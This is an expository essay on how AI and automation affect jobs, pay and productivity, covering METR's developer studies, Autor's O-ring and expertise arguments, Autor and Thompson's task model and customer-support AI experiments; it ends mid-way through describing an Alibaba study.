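Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if the people who depend most on AI refuse to give it up. Suppose ten analysts have used AI for a year, and similar analysts who never had it get 70% of cases right. The company asks the ten to work without it for a morning. Six agree and get 70% right, but the four who refuse would have got 50%. The average for all ten would have been 62%, a loss of 8 points, but the company measures no loss because it only has results for the six who agreed.

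In August 2025, METR (2026) began an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers. It paid 57 developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. But more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR concluded that its results probably understated how much AI speeds developers up, because the experiment missed the people and tasks that would benefit most.

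Selection can also make AI look worse, if the people who hand over their reports were weaker writers all along.

Self-reports can be inaccurate even when everyone takes part. Ulloa and colleagues compared how often product managers said they used generative AI with logs of their queries to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The correlation was only 0.37, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked people in exactly the same order. Part of the gap may come from other AI tools that the logs did not cover. People can also be wrong about what they use AI for. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared participants' answers with their donated chat histories and found that only 12 of 52 had correctly named their most frequent type of use. Participants tended to underreport asking AI subjective personal questions, so the error may be smaller for office work.

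People can even think AI is helping them when it is hindering them. In an earlier METR experiment, from the first half of 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. They believed it was making them faster, as Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research*. Measuring time has since become harder, because some developers now work on something unrelated while an agent runs and struggle to say how long either task took. Usage logs would help measure how often people use AI and how many agents they run, but would not show whether Owen had checked the AI's numbers against the accounts.

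## Autor on why automation can raise the value of human work

Once AI collects the figures and matches the invoices, the company may value Ruth's judgment about the cause of an overrun more than before, or less. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) makes an influential argument that such judgment will often become more valuable. Autor wanted to explain why two centuries of labour-saving machines had not left most people without work. Farming employed 41% of US workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, yet the share of the population in work rose over the century.

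### The argument of 2015

Autor observes that most work combines several kinds of input, such as calculation, judgment and persuasion. A machine usually takes over some tasks, but the product still depends on the others. For example, even if software matches every invoice perfectly, someone still has to explain an overrun. So when a machine makes its part of the work cheaper, faster or more reliable, the remaining human tasks become more valuable.

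Autor illustrates this with the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model. It takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and in the model one failed step ruins the whole product. Suppose a product worth V needs n steps, and step i succeeds with probability qᵢ. Its expected value is

V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Raising qₙ by a small amount adds that amount times V × q₁ × … × qₙ₋₁. The more reliable the other steps are, the more an improvement in the last one is worth.

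For example, a report might be worth $1,000 to management if the figures, the matching and the stated cause are all correct, and nothing otherwise. Ruth could take a course that raises her chance of finding the correct cause from 80% to 90%.

| Reliability of collecting and of matching | Expected value before the course | After the course | Gain from the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% each (Ruth by hand) | $392 | $441 | $49 |
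| 99% each (good AI) | $784 | $882 | $98 |
| 50% each (poor AI) | $200 | $225 | $25 |

Good AI doubles the value of Ruth's extra skill, and poor AI roughly halves it. But this applies only to the steps she still does herself. If AI also found the right cause 99% of the time, the company would have no reason to pay for the course.

Even when a task becomes more valuable, the person who does it may not earn more. Workers have to be able to do the tasks that remain. Autor gives the example of a construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator. That worker's wages will generally fall as excavators spread.

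Pay also depends on how easily other people can enter the job. Autor cites a study of US estate agents, which found that rising house prices drew in so many new agents that average earnings did not rise. Jobs that require years of training protect workers from this kind of competition, at least for a while.

Automation's effect on jobs also depends on demand. Farming became far more productive, but people spent a shrinking share of their income on food, while they have spent a growing share on health care as it improved. Even if demand for one product is limited, people can spend the money they save on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. That helps overall employment but may do little for farm workers.

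### Bank tellers and cash machines

Autor's main example, which he takes from the economist James Bessen, is the bank teller. The number of cash machines in the US rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. Yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, though tellers fell as a share of all jobs. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time on what banks call relationship banking, which involves selling loans, credit cards and investments.

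Between 1988 and 2004, tellers per branch fell by more than a third, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. A third fewer tellers in each of 40% more branches would mean about 7% fewer tellers overall, so the new branches nearly made up for the jobs lost to the machines. Deregulation had also allowed banks to open more branches. Autor warned against treating tellers as typical.

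Teller employment has since fallen considerably. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* reports 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. According to the Bureau, online banking is leading banks to close branches, and newer cash machines and video kiosks reduce the number of tellers each branch needs. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, argues that cash machines took over tasks within the branch, whereas mobile banking removed most people's reason to visit one. The number of branches per person has fallen by nearly 30% since 2009.

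Autor's argument requires the remaining tasks to be necessary for the product. For tellers this stopped being true, because relationship banking at a counter is worth little if customers don't come in. Something similar could happen to Ruth even if AI never learns to explain an overrun as well as she does. If managers could ask an AI about the accounts whenever they liked, they might stop ordering monthly reports.

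Tellers who wanted to move into the newer jobs have also had mixed success. Kiernan reports in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* that only 4% of tellers move into higher-paying roles such as loan officer. Pay for relationship bankers and similar staff fell from nearly $70,000 a year in the early 2010s to about $52,000. These jobs depend on sales and communication skills that people can learn through experience, so competition from new entrants may have held pay down, as Autor's argument would predict. Or banks may have started giving the title to more junior staff.

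### Routine tasks and Polanyi's paradox

People can benefit in the way Autor describes only if machines leave them some tasks. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, proposed a theory of which tasks those would be. They call a task routine if a programmer can write down every step of it as a rule, so a routine task need not be dull or easy. Bookkeeping arithmetic, filing and repetitive assembly work are all routine in this sense.

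Autor divides nonroutine tasks into two groups. Abstract tasks, such as diagnosing a problem or persuading a client, require judgment and creativity. Manual tasks, such as cleaning a room or serving food, require people to adapt to their surroundings. Computers replace people in routine tasks and help them with abstract ones by making information easier to get, but they neither replace nor help people much in manual tasks.

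Using data for 1960 to 1998, Autor and colleagues found that computerization was associated with a decline in routine work, even within industries, occupations and education levels. In an earlier draft, they estimated that such changes in tasks explained 30% to 40% of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Trade and weaker unions also changed the labour market over those decades, so the effect of computers is hard to isolate.

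In his 2015 paper, Autor reported that sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of US employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012, while jobs at the top and bottom of the pay scale grew. But pay at the bottom generally fell between 1999 and 2007. Autor's "strong hunch" was that people who could no longer find routine work had moved into manual jobs, which need little training. The added competition would have lowered manual workers' pay even though machines had not taken over their tasks.

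Computers could not take over the nonroutine tasks because nobody could write the rules for them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that we know more than we can tell, and Autor calls the resulting limit on automation Polanyi's paradox. For example, most children can recognise a chair, but a programmer who defines a chair as having legs, arms, a seat and a back will exclude chairs without arms. If the programmer then makes the arms and back optional, the definition will include small tables.

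### AI that learns tacit skills

Machine learning avoids the problem because nobody has to state the rule. Developers give a system thousands of labelled pictures of chairs, and it learns a statistical rule from them. Autor discussed this approach in 2015 but thought its results were inconsistent. He expected tasks that need flexibility, judgment and common sense to remain very hard to automate.

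That prediction has not held up well. One of his examples of a task that people understand only tacitly was writing a persuasive paragraph, which chat assistants can now do. METR found that recent agents can also finish projects that would take a person about a week. By 2024, Autor had changed his view and described AI as remarkably good at acquiring tacit knowledge. A machine can now learn to recognise a suspicious invoice even though Owen can't explain how he does it.

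Some tasks may still be hard to automate because their results are hard to check. To learn from examples, a system needs some way to tell good results from bad ones, and METR found that models do worse on tasks where this is difficult. In Owen's report, anyone can check the totals against the accounts, but it may take months to find out whether he named the right cause. So the limit on automation may have moved from what people can explain to what they can check. It could move again, since developers are presumably trying to train AI on hard-to-check tasks too.

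Physical work may also remain hard to automate for longer, though not indefinitely. In 2024 Autor cited the failures of self-driving cars as a reason to think that robots able to work in unpredictable settings were a long way off. A year later he and James Manyika, a Google executive, noted that driverless taxis were operating in some cities.

The O-ring argument holds with or without Polanyi's paradox, so reliable AI would still raise the value of the tasks left to people. But the paradox was the reason to expect that plenty of tasks would be left. Without it, we have to ask which tasks AI will automate in each occupation and how much expertise the remaining ones require, as Autor and Thompson (2026) do in *Beyond Job Displacement*.

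### Expert work for more people

In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) argues that AI's ability to learn tacit skills could benefit workers without elite training. Earlier computers made information easier to get, which helped people who use it to make decisions, such as doctors and lawyers, but they also automated much of the office work that others did. AI can help with the decisions themselves, so more workers could use its guidance to do some of what only these professionals do now. Autor thinks this could improve jobs for people without college degrees and make health care, education and legal advice cheaper. He presents this as something societies could achieve, not as a forecast.

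His main precedent is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors could once do. The US had 81,000 nurse practitioners in 2011 and 224,000 in 2022, when their median salary was $125,900. Electronic records helped them make good decisions, but Autor gives most of the credit to the nurses and doctors who set up training and certification from the 1960s and fought the American Medical Association to change the rules. AI that made nurses better at diagnosis would not by itself give them the right to diagnose. Nurse practitioners are also an imperfect model for workers without a degree, since they have a master's.

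Autor also cites experiments in which AI made programmers, writers and customer service agents more productive. In the writing and customer service studies, the less skilled workers gained most, which supports the idea that AI can partly make up for a lack of skill. But the participants did tasks from their own line of work, so the experiments did not test whether paralegals could take over lawyers' work, or whether they would earn more if they did.

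One of the objections Autor answers is that nobody will need human experts if AI supplies expertise cheaply. He replies that someone who has never touched a pair of electrical pliers cannot safely replace a fuse box by watching a YouTube video, because sooner or later the job will differ from the video. An electrician could use the same video well. By the same reasoning, AI would help people who already have a foundation of skill. However, a video's instructions are fixed, while AI can increasingly adapt its instructions to the particular fuse box, so workers may need less of a foundation than the analogy implies.

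Another objection is that AI will automate expertise, as navigation apps did for London taxi drivers who had spent years memorising the streets. Autor points out that radar and radio instead created a need for expertise in air traffic control, a job that could hardly exist without them. Both outcomes are possible, but these examples don't show which is more likely with AI. Autor concedes that, on recent evidence, automation has been outpacing the creation of new kinds of work.

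Autor's proposal faces a harder problem, because by his own definition expertise earns a premium only if it is both necessary and scarce. Suppose lawyers charge $300 an hour to draft contracts, and AI lets paralegals who earn $40 an hour draft them equally well. Competition might bring the price down to $70. Clients would save $230 an hour, paralegals would earn $30 more, and lawyers would lose the work. If AI then improved until anyone could draft a contract, the price would fall further and paralegals would also lose their gain. Autor's proposal therefore works best for workers while AI is good enough to help people with some training but not people with none.

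Autor's more recent work seems to take this into account. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) distinguish technology that levels expertise from technology that creates new tasks. They consider only the second unambiguously good for workers, because it creates demand for new expertise instead of making existing expertise common.

### Designing AI for collaboration

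Since 2024 Autor has written more about how companies should design AI. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) divide tools into those that automate, such as an automatic gearbox, and those that collaborate, such as a stethoscope, which is useful only to someone who knows what to listen for. They don't object to automation that works, but they worry about automation that nearly works, because the person who has to take over when it fails may be out of practice.

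Their example is Air France Flight 447. In June 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, as designed. The crew had little recent experience of flying by hand and faced at least 19 warning and caution messages. They stalled a plane they could still have flown safely, and it crashed.

Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the heads-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight. Pilots using the display fly the plane throughout, so they stay in practice and never have to take over suddenly. According to Autor and Manyika, pilots have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when they land with these displays than when they use automatic landing. They give no figures, though, and pilots may use the two systems in different conditions. It is also unclear how far the comparison applies to office work, where people rarely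 have only seconds to respond. Autor has since studied AI and skill in an experiment on patent drafting.

Autor and Manyika also discuss an experiment in which radiologists received predictions from an AI tool that was more accurate than two-thirds of them. They write that the doctors' accuracy declined, but the result they quote from the researchers is only that it did not improve on average. The doctors often overruled the AI when it was confident and followed it when it was unsure. In 2024 Autor had concluded that radiologists needed training in how to use such tools. In 2025 he and Manyika put more of the blame on the tool's design, because it gave doctors little basis for judging when to trust it and could not take in patients' histories. Both explanations are plausible, and a hospital could test them by giving some doctors training and others a tool that explains its predictions.

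Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One directs an untrained worker through each step of a repair. Another suggests tests to a trained mechanic, fills in the paperwork and provides realistic cases for practice. Either might keep an airline's planes flying, but the first makes a mechanic's training less necessary, while the second makes it more valuable. They expect AI to be better at collaboration than at automation in many jobs, because a tool that works alone has to be almost flawless, while an assistant can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

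This argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable. In August 2025, Autor and Manyika thought that AI probably would not be ready for full automation for most of the next decade. That now looks too cautious for projects whose results are easy to check, though most occupations also include other kinds of work. The case for keeping workers' skills in practice remains strong where they still have to catch the AI's mistakes. Otherwise, a company would need another reason to choose the collaborative tool, such as concern for its workers' pay.

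In *WTF is Pro-Worker AI?*, the economist Joshua Gans writes that he does not know what the term means and is not sure that anyone does. The imaginary maintenance tool that gives step-by-step directions shows the difficulty, because it would make a qualified mechanic's certificate less valuable but could also give a job to someone who could never afford the training.

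## Autor and Thompson on which tasks are automated

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that economists should look at which tasks machines take over as well as how many. Automating an occupation's easy tasks tends to raise its pay and reduce the number of people in it, while automating its hard tasks tends to lower pay and bring more people in. The maintenance tool that directs an untrained worker takes over the hardest part of a mechanic's job, deciding what to do next. A tool that only filled in the paperwork would leave that part to the mechanic.

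Autor and Thompson (2024) define expertise as the capability to perform specific tasks, which earns a premium when few people have it. In the lecture that became their paper, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, they compared school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both prevent collisions, but most adults could quickly learn to guard a crossing, while controllers need long training. The median guard earned $36,370 a year and the median controller $137,380.

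### Two kinds of clerk

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both spent much of their time on routine tasks. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks compiled stock lists and calculated prices. Computers took over many of these tasks in both occupations, with opposite results.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
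| Accounting clerks, hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, number | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

The pay figures account for inflation. Inventory clerks earned 9% more than accounting clerks in 1980, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46% more than inventory clerks.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference between the two occupations to the tasks that remained. Accounting clerks still had to work out why two sets of figures disagreed, which requires training, while inventory clerks were left mainly with counting, stocking and weighing, which most people can do. Counting only the tasks that computers could do would have predicted similar outcomes for both occupations.

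The same task can be one of the easier parts of one occupation and one of the harder parts of another. Matching invoices to a budget is among the simpler things Ruth does, but it might be the most skilled part of an invoice clerk's job. Software that matches invoices could therefore make Ruth's occupation harder to enter and the clerk's easier.

### The model

Autor and Thompson's model ranks tasks and workers by expertise on a scale from 0 to 1, with workers spread evenly along it. A worker at 0.6 can do every task up to 0.6 and none above it. Using a single scale is a simplification, since it implies that a surgeon could also rewire a house, but it keeps the mathematics manageable.

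A worker has to do all of an occupation's tasks except the ones that machines do. For example, professionals file their own travel expenses, a task far below their level, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation. Every occupation in the model also includes generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that anyone can do and machines never take over.

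When machines take over a task, employers need less labour for it, as in other economic models of automation. Employers also no longer need the expertise that the task required. If the task was the last one that kept people out of the occupation, anyone can now enter.

Let p be an occupation's hardest task, I the level up to which machines can do expert tasks, and t the weight of generic tasks. The occupation contains an amount p of expert tasks and t(1 − p) of generic ones. Machines do the expert tasks up to I, or all of them if p is below I, so the automated share of the occupation is

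min(p, I) / (t(1 − p) + p)

Suppose t = 2 and I = 0.5. An occupation with p = 0.4 has 0.4 units of expert tasks and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 units of generic tasks. Machines do all the expert tasks, which make up 0.4/1.6 = 25% of the total, and anyone can do the rest. In an occupation with p = 0.8, machines do a larger share of the tasks, 0.5/1.2 or about 42%, but workers still need expertise of 0.8 to enter.

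Now suppose machines improve and I rises to 0.6.

| Hardest task (p) | Automated share at I = 0.5 | Who can enter | Automated share at I = 0.6 | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 25% | Anyone | 25% | Anyone |
| 0.55 | 34% | Top 45% of workers | 38% | Anyone |
| 0.80 | 42% | Top 20% | 50% | Top 20% |

In the occupation with p = 0.55, only about 3% of tasks still need human expertise at the start, but 55% of workers can't enter the occupation because they can't do those tasks. As I rises towards 0.55, pay increases because machines help each worker produce more and nobody new can qualify. Once I passes 0.55, people from lower-paid occupations move in until pay falls to their level, and the number of workers jumps. Rising pay therefore doesn't show that an occupation's expertise is safe from automation.

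In the occupation with p = 0.8, each worker also produces more, and the same number of people qualify, so pay rises. Workers in occupations that were already open to anyone gain too, because people in a richer economy still need what they produce. People whose expertise lies between 0.5 and 0.6, a tenth of the workforce, lose. In the model, every advance in automation raises total output but leaves some people worse off.

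### Measuring expertise from word frequency

To test the model, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that would work for hundreds of occupations. They assumed that experts develop short words for things they discuss often but other people rarely do. One economist can say "elasticity" to another, for example, but would have to explain the idea to most other people. Tasks whose descriptions use rare, specialised words should therefore require more expertise.

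They took word frequencies from a 1995 guide for educators, which covers school and college texts. Rare words are not always specialised ("pernicious" appears in law, medicine and literature), so the guide also takes into account how widely each word occurs across subjects. A word's score is

10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

where U is its frequency per million words, adjusted for that spread. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "color" is about a thousand times as common. Autor and Thompson subtract the score from 100, so that a higher number means more expertise. They then average the words in each task and the tasks in each occupation, and express the results in standard deviations from the average occupation.

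The results are often sensible. In slides for a 2026 lecture, also titled *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) report a score of −8.1 for guarding street crossings and 4.2 for monitoring aircraft as they arrive, refuel and leave. Occupations that score higher also pay more. One standard deviation of expertise went with 16 log points more pay in 1980 and 31 in 2018. (Log points are close to percentages when they are small.)

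Autor and Thompson later wrote in their 2026 essay, *Beyond Job Displacement*, that these two figures hold even after controlling for education. But in the paper, they calculated both figures without that control. With it, the figures fall to about 14 and 17 log points. Expertise still predicts pay, but education accounts for much of the apparent growth in the premium.

Some of the measure's scores are also misleading. Managers' tasks score low because their descriptions are vague, such as "prepare plans", and higher-scoring managerial occupations pay somewhat less than lower-scoring ones. "Mop" looks like an expert word because it is rare in textbooks, a problem Autor and Thompson partly correct with a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know. A newer task, placing product listings where online shoppers will see them, scores 4.9, higher than monitoring aircraft, probably because "online"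 was rare in school texts before 1995. Errors like this could make newly added tasks seem more expert than they are.

### Tasks that occupations lost and gained

Autor and Thompson compared the tasks in a 1977 government dictionary of occupations with those in the 2018 edition of O*NET. The two sources rarely describe a task in the same words, so the researchers used an AI model to turn each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, which are similar for descriptions with similar meanings. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. They set the cutoff for a close match after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

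File clerks, for example, sometimes punched data into cards in 1977 and typed it into computers in 2018, so the method counts the first task as removed and the second as added. File clerks lost 13% of their tasks. These were easier than the rest, so losing them raised the occupation's expertise by 0.23 standard deviations. But the tasks they gained were even easier and lowered it by 0.28, so the occupation's expertise changed little overall.

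A task may disappear from an occupation because an employer automated it, gave it to another occupation, sent it abroad or stopped needing it.

### Pay and employment in 303 occupations

Autor and Thompson then looked at whether these changes predicted pay and employment in 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018. The table shows their estimates, each of which holds constant the variable in the other row and the broad type of occupation.

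| Change over a decade | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

These are differences from what would otherwise have happened. When the expertise a job requires rises, pay rises and employment falls, as they would if fewer people could do the job. When the number of tasks rises, both rise, as they would if employers wanted more of the work. Someone who looked only at the number of tasks would miss the first pattern.

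Pay tended to rise when an occupation lost easy tasks or gained hard ones, and to fall when it lost hard tasks or gained easy ones. Most of the evidence on employment comes from tasks that occupations lost. The estimate for added tasks has the expected sign but is too imprecise to be very informative.

On its own, the change in expertise accounts for only about 4% of the variation in pay growth across occupations and 2% of the variation in employment growth. Measurement error probably lowers these figures, but the relationship is still much weaker than the two clerk occupations suggest.

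It is also unclear who received the higher pay. If an occupation's least skilled workers leave, its average pay rises even if nobody gets a raise. Autor and Thompson's estimates were too imprecise to separate this effect from higher pay for the people who stayed. An accounting clerk from 1980 who kept the job may have gained much less than 39%, and a colleague who could not do the harder work may have had to leave.

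The lecture slides compare workers in the same occupation, using a 2008 survey in which 1,295 workers described their duties in their own words. Those who described more expert duties earned slightly more than others with similar education and experience, but the result is only marginally significant.

### The test with routine tasks

The causation could also run the other way. If an occupation's pay fell for some other reason, employers might have redesigned it around easier tasks. To address this, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. This prediction uses only tasks from before most computerization, so later changes in pay could not have influenced it.

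Routine tasks fell from 50% of all tasks in 1977 to 32% in 2018. Losing all their routine tasks would have raised the expertise required of accounting clerks by about 2 standard deviations, but lowered it by about the same amount for payroll clerks, whose pay was similar in 1980.

Relative pay rose in occupations that the calculation predicted would become more expert, and fell in those it predicted would become less so. This helps explain the long-standing puzzle of why pay often held up in routine occupations even though computers clearly reduced employment in them. Autor and Thompson describe the test as causal, and it is stronger evidence than the simple correlations. But occupations whose hardest tasks were routine may also have differed in other ways, such as their exposure to foreign competition.

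The result for employment is less secure. Across all 300 occupations in this test, predicted expertise had almost no relationship with employment. A clear negative relationship appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations whose employment had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and milling machines. They point out that the model assumes every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do, and that trade probably also hurt these four. Excluding them is reasonable for studying what happens when machines take over part of an occupation, but less helpful for AI, because people also want to know what happens when machines take over nearly all of one.

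Bank tellers, Autor's earlier example, are missing from this test for a related reason. Every task on their 1977 list was routine, so no tasks were left whose expertise could be measured.

### Applying the model to AI

In their essay, Autor and Thompson apply the model to software engineers. AI automates senior engineers' simpler tasks, such as standard code and routine debugging, so they can spend more time on design, and their pay will probably rise. For junior engineers, AI automates the expert part of the job, which was writing working code. The model therefore implies that entry-level pay will fall, while employment may grow as people with less technical skill enter. So far, however, employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen.

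The opposite could happen in medicine. If AI becomes good at diagnosis, doctors may lose some of the premium they earn for it, while nurse practitioners could take on tasks that the law often reserves for doctors. Patients in rural areas might find it easier to get care. This again depends on changes to the rules, which Autor and Thompson expect medical associations to resist.

Automation can also lower the skill an occupation requires and later raise it. Stock-control systems at Amazon took over much of the thinking in warehouse jobs and left people to fetch and carry. Amazon now plans to replace many of those workers with robots, and the remaining jobs may become fewer, more technical and better paid.

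In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) model AI as lowering the expertise that people need to enter an occupation. In their model, the effect on pay depends on whether the increase in each worker's output outweighs the increase in the number of people who can do the work. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, reports suggestive evidence that the predicted productivity gains are larger in occupations that need more expertise. He also argues that experiments can mislead when they give junior and senior workers the same task, because their jobs differ. At a law firm, for example, an associate drafts memos and a partner manages clients, so AI that drafts memos affects them very differently.

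### How well the evidence carries over to AI

The estimates describe changes relative to the rest of the economy. MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* quotes Thompson as saying that GPS led to lower wages for taxi drivers but many more of them. In the lecture's charts, the number of drivers rose from 40% above its 1980 level in 2000 to 249% above it in 2018. But their hourly pay also rose, from 12% to 16% above its 1980 level. It fell only in comparison with other occupations, whose pay went from 13% to 20% above. If AI slowed or reversed pay growth across the whole economy, an occupation could do well by this measure while its workers became poorer. (Ride-hailing apps also spread in those years, so GPS may not explain all of the growth in drivers.)

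The data end in 2018, before chat assistants. Most of the tasks that disappeared were routine, whereas AI can also learn tacit skills. According to the lecture slides, the paper "predicts the past". The reasoning about entry barriers could still apply to AI, but the size of the effects may be quite different.

Autor and Thompson also assume, in the version of the model they solve, that machines automate the easiest expert tasks first and work upwards. They note that the model's general structure allows any order, and their essay gives a historical exception in which early factories replaced skilled weavers and left people with the simple work of tending the machines. AI may not work upwards either. The 2024 lecture reproduced an earlier study in which higher-paid occupations were generally more exposed to language models.

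Suppose AI first learns to do the tasks between 0.7 and 0.8, at the top of the occupation with p = 0.8. Workers at 0.7 can now enter, so the qualified share of the workforce rises from 20% to 30%. Pay could fall even though people still have to do the tasks between 0.5 and 0.7. If AI learns tasks in an irregular order, an occupation may become easier to enter, then harder, then easier again.

In their model, Autor and Thompson also assume that once a machine can do a task, nobody needs the expertise for it. This assumption works well for arithmetic, because people rarely need to check a calculator, but less well for reports like Owen's, which someone still has to check. As long as employers need people who can check the AI's hardest work, part of the barrier to entry will remain, and with it part of the premium.

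Another assumption is that demand is elastic, meaning that people spend more in total on an occupation's output when it gets cheaper. If the price of bookkeeping falls by 20% and customers buy 30% more of it, they spend 4% more. If they buy only 10% more, they spend 12% less, and employers may need fewer bookkeepers however many people qualify. Autor and Thompson accept that inelastic demand could also explain why the number of accounting clerks fell. Average pay could still have risen if the least skilled clerks left the occupation first.

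Data on vacancies could help distinguish the two explanations. If employers can't find enough people with the right expertise, jobs should stay open for a long time. If employers need fewer people, there should be few vacancies and many applicants for each. The difference matters to workers because training more accounting clerks would help only in the first case.

### If AI can do nearly every expert task

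As I approaches 1, the model has fewer winners with valuable expertise. At I = 0.9, 90% of workers have expertise that no employer needs, and they compete for generic work. Their pay still rises in the model, because machines make the rest of the economy more productive and only people can do the generic tasks.

Pay in the remaining expert occupations also rises, but the proof requires machines to be productive enough, and the required productivity rises steeply near the top of the scale. With the values that Autor and Thompson use for their charts, machines have to be about 5 times as productive as people if automation stops at 0.5 on the scale, and almost 700 times if it stops at 0.9. One reason is that the model has a fixed amount of capital, which has to cover more tasks as automation expands. Pay might still rise if machines are less productive than this, but the proof doesn't guarantee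 it.

The assumption about generic tasks is more important. If robots could also stock shelves and greet customers, workers without useful expertise could do nothing that machines couldn't. Employers would not pay them more than a machine costs for the same work. Something like this has already happened to telephone operators, but they could look for work in other occupations.

Autor and Thompson consider two possible futures. In one, AI creates demand for expertise that we can't yet imagine. This has happened before: about 60% of US workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new expertise usually benefits different people from those who lost the old kind, and it may arrive too slowly. In the other future, human labour loses its scarcity value, and most people have nothing to sell. Workers now receive roughly 60% of the income in rich economies. Autor and Thompson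 are confident that most adults will still work in fairly familiar jobs in 2030, but less sure about 2040 and 2050.

They propose policies that could help in either case. One is to give everyone a share in productive assets from birth, so that people's income depends less on their labour. Another is to use AI for realistic simulations, like flight simulators, in which people can learn new expertise by practising it. They also recommend wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. A US programme for workers displaced by trade covered half the loss for up to two years. People who qualified found work about three months sooner than similar workers who did not, and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments. Wage insurance suits the first future better, because it pays only people who find another job.

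## Performance while the AI is in use

Autor and Thompson studied pay and employment, not how much more people produce with AI. Some of the best evidence on productivity comes from customer support, where companies already record how long each conversation takes and whether it solved the customer's problem.

### A chat assistant in customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support workers who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat for a large US software company. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, and workers spent most of that time finding out what was wrong. The company introduced an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. The assistant's developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best workers. Workers could use, edit or ignore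 each suggestion.

Only two trainers taught people to use the assistant, so the company introduced it gradually, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Workers in the same team got it in different months, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate its effect. For example, if a worker goes from solving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5 after getting the assistant, while workers still waiting for it go from 2.0 to 2.2, the estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.3 problems an hour. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison, but a small pilot in which the company chose at random gave similar results.

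The real estimate was also 0.3 problems an hour, a 15% increase on the earlier average of 1.97. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed, so on average workers did not get faster by doing worse work.

With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems an hour. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed, but they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and got slightly lower satisfaction scores. Less experienced workers also gained more. New workers with the assistant were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that workers without it took eight to ten months to reach.

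These results fit how the developer trained the assistant. Its suggestions were based on what the best workers do, so weaker workers could learn from them but the best workers had little to learn. The best workers may also have accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written better replies. Like everyone else, they followed the suggestions more often over time, even though the assistant did little for them.

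On average, workers followed 38% of the AI assistant's suggestions. Productivity rose by about 10% among the fifth of workers who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, and by about 25% among the fifth who followed the most. But workers chose how closely to follow the assistant, so those who followed it most closely may have been the people it helped most.

### What workers did during outages

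Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages of the assistant, which lasted a few minutes or hours, to test whether people had learned from it or only come to rely on it. Chats were 10% to 15% shorter than before the company introduced the assistant when it was working, and 15% to 25% shorter during outages. Outages were rare, so these estimates are too noisy to show that people were faster without the assistant, but there is no sign that people had become slower.

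The timing also suggests learning. During an outage one month after getting the assistant, workers were not much faster than before they had it, but after three months they were clearly faster. The improvement occurred among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, not among those who often ignored them. Both groups had gained months of experience, so experience alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

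But workers who followed the AI closely may have been keener to learn in general. The researchers also knew only how long each chat lasted, not whether the worker had solved the problem, so a worker who gave up sooner during an outage would look more skilled.

### Access and use at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and better-controlled experiment with a similar assistant at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave the assistant to a random 2,895 of 5,940 support workers who handled returns, refunds and deliveries and had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

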